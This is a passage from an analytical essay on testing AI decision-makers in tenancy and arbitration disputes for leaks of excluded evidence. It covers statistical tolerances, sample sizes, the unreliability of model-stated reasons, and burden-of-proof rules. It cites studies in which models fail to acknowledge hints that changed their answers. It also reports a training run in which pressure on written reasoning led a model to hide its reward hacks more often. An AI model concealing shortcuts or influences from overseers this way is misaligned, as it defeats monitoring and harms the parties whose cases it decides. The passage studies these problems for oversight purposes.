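Suppose the operator decided before the test to accept a net leak of up to 2 points in either direction. The operator can show separation within that tolerance only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. The interval runs from 1.1 to 6.1, so the operator has not shown separation. The operator also has not shown that the leak exceeds the tolerance, because a true leak of 1.5 points would fit the data too.

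The operator has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because almost any result can pass a limit chosen afterwards. Someone who had already seen these figures could choose 7 points and declare success, or report only that the ruling removed 88% of the message's effect. The operator can't derive the right tolerance from statistics alone, because it depends on what the tenants stand to lose. A tolerance of 2 points means accepting that up to 20 more tenants in every thousand may lose because of something the model was not supposed to use.

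A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no leak, though people often read it that way. Suppose the operator had tried only 50 cases, and three decisions had turned against tenants while one had turned the other way. The difference would be nowhere near significant, but the interval would run from roughly −4 to 12 points. The test would have failed to find a leak mainly because it was too small. Wistrich and colleagues' search experiment had a similar weakness. An operator who relied on significance would also have a reason to keep tests small, since a smaller test is less likely to find a leak.

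By contrast, a very large test can detect a leak that is statistically significant but within tolerance. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 points and the tolerance is 2 points, the operator has shown that the material has an effect, but one small enough to accept.

### How many cases a test needs

The test of 500 cases had little chance of succeeding. With 42 changed decisions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the interval would have extended beyond the 2-point tolerance even if exactly 21 decisions had changed in each direction.

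The operator can estimate the number of cases it needs before running the full test. If f is the share of decisions that change in either direction and t is the tolerance, both written as fractions, the number is roughly

n = 10.5 × f / t².

The 10.5 is (1.96 + 1.28)², which gives a system with no net leak an 80% chance of passing on a 95% interval. The table gives the results for two values of f. The lower, 4.8%, is the share of decisions that changed when the operator ran the absent version again, and the higher, 8.4%, is the share that changed between the absent and excluded versions.

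| Tolerance (percentage points) | Cases needed if 4.8% of decisions change | Cases needed if 8.4% change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 560 | 980 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 8,800 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 35,000 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases. These figures are also optimistic, because they are based on a true net leak of zero. If the true leak is 1 point and the tolerance is 2, the system meets the standard, but the operator needs about 6,600 cases at the higher rate of change to have the same chance of passing.

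A tribunal that hears forty cases a year does not have the thousands of suitable files that a large insurer may have. It may have to accept a wide tolerance, borrow cases from elsewhere, or keep the material out of the deciding call so that it relies less on the test.

### Why more runs cannot replace more cases

Running a few cases many times is not a substitute for testing more cases. Five cases with 100 runs each produce as many decisions as 500 cases with one run each, but they mostly show what the model does with those five tenants. If the admission happens to make no difference in any of the five, further runs will confirm that more precisely without showing whether it matters for other tenants.

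The variance of the average leak, which is its standard error squared, makes the problem clear:

variance = (B + W/k) / n.

Here n is the number of cases and k is the number of runs of each version per case. W is the ordinary variation between single runs, and B is how much the true leak differs between cases. Adding runs per case reduces only the part that comes from W, while adding cases reduces both parts.

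In the invented example, W is about 0.048 and B about 0.035. Running each version of the 500 cases ten times would reduce the margin of error from 2.5 points to about 1.7, and further runs could not bring it below 1.6. If the operator instead used the same number of model calls to run each version of 5,000 cases once, the margin would be about 0.8 points.

Kapetanovic and colleagues correctly treated their 20 texts as the cases, despite having a huge number of scores. They repeatedly drew new sets of 20 from the originals, with some texts appearing more than once and others not at all, and measured how much the average effect varied. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the 95% interval for the drop in score was 0.25 to 1.14 points. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that treating every score as a separate case would have given an interval of about 0.66 to 0.76. That interval would have been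 precise for these 20 texts, but readers would probably have thought it described the grader in general.

Invented cases can cause the same problem less visibly. If someone writes 20 basic disputes and has a program change the names, dates and sums to produce 500 files, files made from the same dispute will tend to leak in similar ways. The operator should resample the 20 disputes, not the 500 files.

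### When errors in opposite directions cancel

The net leak can be zero even when many decisions have changed. Suppose 21 decisions had turned against tenants and 21 in their favour. The totals for the absent and excluded versions would then both be 200, but the changes in favour of some tenants would not help those who lost because of the message. This could happen if the model treated the admission as confirmation where there were photographs of the damage, but favoured the tenant too much where the landlord had little proof.

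When the absent version was run again, 24 decisions changed through ordinary variation, while adding the excluded message changed 42. The extra 18 are more than chance would usually produce, so they suggest a leak even though the average has not moved. The operator should set one tolerance for the net leak and another for the number of changed decisions beyond ordinary variation. It can also look at strong and weak cases separately if it defines the groups beforehand.

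Christian and Mazor ran into this problem when they put a redacted copy of a scenario after the original.

The operator can also investigate a single decision. Suppose one tenant complains that the admission decided her case. The operator runs her file 200 times without the message and 200 times with the message submitted and then excluded. The model decides against her in 30% of the first group and 45% of the second, a difference of 15 points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. Runs are the right unit here because the question concerns only her case. The result shows that the message made losing more likely, but it cannot prove that the message changed the one decision she received, which might have gone against her anyway.

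Testing each of 500 cases this way at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 25 by chance, even if the excluded material had affected none of the decisions.

### Why the model's reasons do not settle the matter

A much easier check is to read the reasons the model gives and see whether they rely on the excluded material. If the decision says the tenant must pay because she admitted the damage in mediation, the operator has found the same kind of error that the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Moore*. But reasons that leave the admission out are weak evidence that it had no effect.

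In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hints, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Young cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints as little as 25% of the time.

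Nobody had told these models to ignore the hints, so they had no obvious reason not to mention them. A model told not to use an admission may be even less likely to cite it, whether or not the admission affected its decision.

Graders seem to be worse at acknowledging such influences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six older models chose between two pieces of creative writing, one labelled 1950 and the other 2025. Swapping the labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points towards the "new" text, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. When the graders compared factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. An operator who counted mentions would therefore have been most suspicious of one of the few graders that disclosed the influence. Mentioning the excluded item can also be harmless, for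 instance if the model writes only that it has set the item aside.

Many models write private reasoning before the answer that the user sees, and an operator who stores only the answer will lose a lot of evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for words related to a planted hint and found them in 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. The presence of such a word does not prove that the model admitted relying on the hint.

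Models can also give misleading reasons when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with an argument each time. Each argument might convince someone who saw only one of the questions. The contradiction appears only when the same model's answers to both questions are compared, which is also how the four-version test finds a leak.

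Reasons can describe the evidence accurately and still not explain the decision. Xu had four graders judge whether the evidence supported each factual claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The graders had instructions not to reduce such cases to one side, with three worked examples.

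In one version of the experiment, a grader first listed the evidence for and against the claim. A fresh call then received the evidence and this list and gave the verdict. The table covers the claims the dataset labels as conflicting.

| Model grader | Verdicts for one side only | Of these, verdicts where the grader's own list included opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 |
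| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 |

In at least two-thirds of their one-sided verdicts, the two strongest graders ruled against evidence they had written down themselves, typically two items. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because a grader can list two weak points against a claim and still reasonably think it is true. People also disagree about which evidence really conflicts. When two reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10.

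Even so, the result shows that a good list of evidence does not reveal how a model got from the list to the verdict. In the tenancy example, the model might list only the photographs and the inspection report and describe both correctly, but still decide against the tenant more readily than that evidence justifies because of the admission, and the list would not show this.

Making the model set out its evidence first may still improve its decisions. Tapwal and colleagues had graders write notes on each summary with quotations from the source, locked the notes, and had the graders score the summaries from the notes alone. This made the graders markedly less sensitive to labels. In Xu's tests, listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims for three of the four graders, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%. But GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly called 20% of the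 one-sided claims conflicting, up from 9%. Neither method can help much if the excluded item is already in the context when the model writes its notes, because the item can affect which details the model records.

Explanations are more useful when the operator compares them across versions. Tapwal and colleagues look at cases where swapping labels left the verdict unchanged and measure how much the explanation's wording changed. If a tenant loses with or without the admission, but the model calls her "evasive" only when the admission is in the file, the material has affected how the model assesses her evidence. It might change the verdict in a closer case. Some wording also varies from run to run, so the operator has to compare the change with the difference between two runs without the admission.

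Training a model not to cite excluded material could make its stated reasons less informative without making its decisions more independent of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers were looking for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

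Reward hacking is different from relying on an excluded admission, and this was a single small run. But a penalty for citing the admission would create a similar pressure, since the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the admission while still deciding against the tenant because of it. If the operator trains the model, it should compare the decisions across all four versions again afterwards, on cases not used in training.

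## Whether an AI decision-maker should get the presumption given to judges

Testing a model for leaks can take thousands of cases, so it matters who has to do it. Courts don't require such evidence about judges. If AI systems also received the presumption of disregard, an operator could leave excluded material in the context, add an instruction to ignore it, and wait for the losing party to prove a leak.

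Canadian law makes it hard to prove that excluded evidence swayed a judge. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), quoted at length in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013), a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into his reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the copying did not show that he had failed to think for himself. Judges have a presumption of integrity and impartiality, which only "cogent evidence" can rebut. The Court's examples include unintelligible reasons, a decision issued before counsel's submissions arrived, and a judge overheard saying that he would find for one side regardless of the evidence. None of these would reveal that a conscientious judge had been swayed by a confession she was trying to ignore.

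### The grounds for trusting judges

The Court based the presumption mainly on the judge's oath. An oath gives a judge a reason to try to disregard inadmissible material, and if she breaks it she risks her reputation and perhaps her job. An operator can copy the oath into a model's instructions, but there it is only another instruction to disregard the material. The operator can, however, make its own promise, such as that the deciding call did not receive the March letter, and a court can hold the company to it. This promise is much easier to check than a judge's promise to disregard the letter, because the call's input is a text file that can be read.

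Judges also get the presumption because they have legal training and experience in applying the exclusionary rules. A decision-maker can be good at law and still be easily swayed, so legal skill alone doesn't justify giving an AI the same presumption, although Lawfare reports that the leading models have become substantially better at sustained legal analysis.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested how much a model's decision depends on who argues the case. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models served as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. Twenty models or versions of models then decided the cases, each time after reading the facts and one argument for each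 side, written by different advocates. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each should win about half the time if the quality of the argument doesn't affect the judge model.

For each pair of advocates, the researchers measured persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate is above one half.

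Every judge model was persuadable. Averaged over all the pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranged from about 60% to 63%, and DeepSeek's from 66% to 70%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The 63% came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, with reasoning set to the minimum. This low figure probably doesn't show independence, since a judge that chose at random would look completely unpersuadable on this measure. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the less persuadable models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

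These results undermine the idea that a model competent in law will decide on the merits whatever else it reads. They don't measure a leak, because the models were supposed to consider the arguments. The study also had no human judges for comparison. The results suggest that skilled advocacy could distort the admissibility ruling too. In the roofing dispute, the side with the better advocate might persuade the model in the first call to admit the March letter even though the parties' agreement bars it. Even a completely separate deciding call can't correct that mistake, so the parties need a way to challenge the admissibility ruling.

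Written reasons are another ground for the presumption, because an appeal court can find an error that the judge has written down, as in *Moore*. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Teskey (L.M.)* (2007), an appellant can displace the presumption by showing that a reasonable person would see the reasons as an after-the-fact justification of the verdict. A model can easily produce reasons for every decision, but they often omit what influenced it. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the winner a model named occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it. The losing party is still entitled to know why she lost, but a copy of what the model received protects better against a leak than its reasons do.

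Appeals could work better for AI systems than for judges, because a reviewer can inspect the model's context and run the case again without the excluded item. That advantage disappears if the operator didn't save the context or no longer has the model.

The argument from the shortage of judges doesn't apply to AI decision-makers. In *Cojocaru*, the Court defended copying partly on the ground that judges are busy and the public needs timely decisions. The same reasoning supports the presumption that judges disregard evidence they have excluded. If hearing excluded evidence disqualified a judge, every successful challenge to a confession in a trial without a jury would require a second judge, and a small court may not have one. An AI operator can get a fresh decision-maker by sending another request.

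The argument from finality applies in part to AI decision-makers. Neither a tenant nor her landlord wants the dispute to remain open for years, and if losers could reopen a judge's decision merely by alleging an unconscious influence, they would often do so. With an AI system, a saved context can settle many such allegations quickly. But if every losing tenant could demand 200 test runs of her case, disputes could become harder to finish than in court. The parties need a deadline for challenges and a limit on what they can ask the operator to test.

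### Systems that already draft decisions

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, offers a service called the AI Arbitrator. It began with two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it. The AAA says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the human is responsible for catching any mistakes and that every award is the human's own.

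Under the rules, the AI and the human arbitrator will consider only the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions. This excludes any information about the hotel from the AI's training or the web, but not the March letter if the roofer includes it in its submission. The rules contain no procedure for objecting to an item before the AI reads it. They do let the AAA or the human arbitrator direct the AI and deal with situations the rules don't cover, so a human could presumably order a redaction, though the AI may have summarised the letter by then.

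The hotel can comment on the AI's summaries and might notice the letter there. But according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties don't see the AI's analyses of the key issues or its draft award. The letter could affect either without the hotel finding out. A party can request copies of case documents stored on the platform, but the rules don't specify whether these include the AI's analyses. The rules also don't require the AAA to record the exact context or model version used to produce a draft. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

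Human review doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the draft awards the roofer $55,000 because of the letter, but gives the cost of repairing the leak as the reason. The human arbitrator may ignore the letter, find the repair estimate plausible and sign the award. Even if the presumption of disregard is true of the human, the letter has affected the award through the draft.

Courts are moving in a similar direction. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "simulated judgments" model, in which language models help write judicial opinions while the human judge keeps ultimate control. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports a UK government plan to give Crown Court judges AI legal assistants. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing "research and case analysis" is shaping decisions even if it doesn't make them. Most judiciaries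 have regulated AI through scattered guidance, but the Supreme Court of India issued draft regulations on 3 June 2026, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

### Three possible rules

One option is to presume that AI systems disregard excluded material, as judges are presumed to. The best argument for this is cost. A claimant pays $2,500 for an AI-led arbitration at the AAA, and a small provider could not test 2,200 cases every time it changed models and still charge that little. Requiring such tests might close the only forum open to people who can't afford a lawyer, to prevent an effect that may be small. Some models have also shown no measurable effect in some tests, so it would be wrong to assume that excluded material influences every decision when it is in the model's context.

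If an AI decision-maker got this presumption, the losing party would have to prove that the excluded material affected the decision, without having the context, the model or the money for tests. The presumption given to judges is at least supported by their oath and by the shortage of judges. A provider can also avoid most of the cost of testing by keeping the material out of the model call that makes the decision.

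The second option is to presume a leak until the operator's tests show otherwise. The operator chose the system, controls the records and can run the four versions of each case. It also has little reason to look for leaks unless it has to. *Jackson v. Denno* partly supports this approach, since the U.S. Supreme Court did not require Jackson to prove that the confession had influenced the jury. The presumption can also deal with evidence that the model must see for one purpose and ignore for another, which redaction cannot handle.

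However, a passing result describes the model's average performance over past cases, not its performance in the tenant's case. It also applies only to the model that the operator tested. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which three people from Kleros, a company that runs a dispute resolution platform, gave models 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently from Opus 4.7. Ten of those changes favoured the exchange, raising its win rate from 86% to 95%. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, a split this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time.

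The explanations suggested that Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the exchange had no authentication evidence linking him to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found the exchange's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved his claim. These cases involved no excluded evidence, so they don't show that the leak would differ between versions. But an operator can't assume that it would stay the same when so much else about the decisions changed.

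The third option is to require that the deciding model never receives the material. An auditor can check compliance by reading one file, with no need to agree on a tolerance or estimate an average. If it turns out that an item should have been admitted, the operator can add it and run the case again.

A strict version of this rule can't apply to a fact in the model's weights or to evidence that the parties may use for a limited purpose. It might also encourage an operator to cut the hotel's whole June email as a precaution. So the third rule makes sense as the default, and the second should apply where removing the material would also remove admitted evidence. The operator should have to justify that exception case by case, because otherwise operators will routinely use "the model needs the full file" as an excuse.

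### The objection about double standards

Judges failed to disregard prejudicial material in most of the experiments on them, but the law still trusts them to disregard it. It can therefore seem unfair to reject an AI system that the material might influence less than it influences a judge. If the alternative is a judge who has read the same letter, rejecting the AI could leave the hotel worse off.

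This is a good argument against comparing AI with an imaginary perfect judge, but a weaker one for extending the presumption to AI, because the law doesn't apply one standard to all humans either. Jurors leave the room while admissibility is argued, even though some of them could probably disregard a confession. Courts trust a decision-maker to disregard prejudicial material only where keeping it from them is impractical, and keeping it from an AI system is usually practical.

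Scale also matters. If one model decides 100,000 claims, a leak that changes the outcome for 2 people in every 100 harms 2,000 people. A large court system may do just as much damage, because judges share biases too, and in the experiments they leaned in the same direction. But one operator can remove the cause from all 100,000 files by changing its software, which no court can do for its judges.

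The objection is stronger when the prejudicial material has to stay in the AI's context. It would be unreasonable to require that the material have no effect at all on the AI's decision, and then give the case to a judge whom it affects more. The operator could instead be allowed to show that such material affects its system no more than it affects judges in similar cases. That would require data on judges deciding those kinds of cases, which mostly doesn't exist.

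### Who has to prove what

The operator should have the burden of proof. It should first have to show that the deciding call did not receive the excluded material. If it can, the decision stands unless the other side identifies something specific, such as a line in the accounts that reveals the March offer, which the operator then has to answer. If the material was in the context, the operator has to show through testing that the leak is within a tolerance set beforehand. If it can't, the decision should be set aside, and the losing party should not have to prove that the leak changed her result.

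A recent Quebec case illustrates why the burden shouldn't be on the loser. An accommodation provider and its association claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on AI-generated authorities that did not exist. These were central to his reasoning, so the court held that he had in effect delegated his decision. The court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure that the parties chose. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, as Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* emphasises. Parties who consent to an AI draft, as the AAA's parties do, may therefore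 be in a different position.

The claimants in Quebec could prove their case because anyone could check the cited authorities and find that they didn't exist. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such an obvious sign. An award influenced by a settlement offer need not contain any sign of it, since every case it cites could be real and every sentence about the roof could be true.

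A reviewer therefore needs a record that the operator makes at the time of the decision:

- **The exact context of the deciding call.** This includes the operator's instructions, any saved memory, and everything that the model's tools returned. A list of the documents in the file isn't enough, since the offer might be in a summary or a line of metadata.
- **The ruling and the redactions.** The reviewer has to see what was excluded and why, and compare the original with the redacted file to find missed traces and unnecessary cuts.
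- **The model, its version and settings, and the service that ran it.** "Claude" would not be a sufficient description of the decision-maker in the Kleros experiment.
- **Every run of the case.** If the record contains only the run that became the decision, nobody can tell whether the operator discarded others.
- **The test results for that version.** These should come with the tolerance and the date when the operator set it.

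The operator could alter such a record later. One protection is to give both parties a cryptographic hash of the context when the call is made. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and changing even one word produces a different string. The parties can't learn anything useful about a long file from its hash, but they can use the hash later to check that the reviewer has the same file the model had.

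The record also creates a new risk because it contains the excluded letter. A reviewer who reads all of it to check for a leak can decide whether the first decision was valid, but should leave any new decision about what the hotel owes to a fresh model call that has not seen the letter.

### Running the case again

When a jury learns something it shouldn't, the judge can declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict. A second trial requires a new jury, the witnesses have to return, and the accused may spend the wait in prison. Courts therefore have a strong reason to let some mistakes pass. In *R. v. Khan*, the jury received a transcript that referred to comments ruled inadmissible on a voir dire. The Supreme Court of Canada (2000) heard argument on whether the trial had still been fair and, according to its docket, dismissed Khan's appeal a year later. In the Quebec arbitration,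 the dispute dated from 2021, but the claimants had to start again with a new arbitrator, and the court gave the parties 60 days to choose one.

An operator can remove the letter and rerun an AI decision within minutes, which takes away most of the reason to tolerate a leak. But easy reruns would also give losing parties a strong reason to allege leaks. The mediation message raised the tenant's chance of losing from 30% to 45%, and a clean rerun restores it to 30%. Another tenant, whose file never contained excluded material, may also have a 30% chance of losing. If she could get a second run after a loss, her chance of losing both would be only 9%.

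The danger is greater if the operator can choose among the results. If each run has a 30% chance of going against the tenant, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one decision against the tenant. A landlords' association that ran the service could keep that decision and publish the sensible reasons given for it.

The reviewer should therefore decide whether the first decision was valid before anyone runs the case again. If it was invalid, the operator discards it and makes one new decision by the procedure it uses for everyone, with the same model version where possible. The new decision stands whatever it is. Getting the same result twice doesn't prove the leak was harmless, because the tenant had a 30% chance of losing the clean run anyway. A party who deliberately put the excluded item in the file shouldn't be able to demand a rerun, or anyone expecting to lose could plant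 a settlement letter to get a second decision.

The operator can reduce the role of chance by running each case several times and taking the majority decision. A tenant with a 30% chance of losing a single run has about an 8% chance of losing a majority of 11 runs, while a tenant with a 60% chance of losing a single run has about a 75% chance. The operator has to use the same number of runs for first decisions and reruns, since otherwise a leak would improve some people's chances and worsen others'. The Kleros experimenters suggest panels of different models, which could also average out the models' biases. But if every model on the panel reads the March letter, the letter may bias them all in the same direction.

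Having the AI write a new draft without the letter is enough to fix a leak only if the decision-maker is entirely a machine. Under the AAA's rules, a human arbitrator finalises the award, and after a leak the arbitrator may have read both the letter and a draft influenced by it. An arbitrator who has read them can't be expected to forget them, so the parties would need a new arbitrator as well as a new draft.
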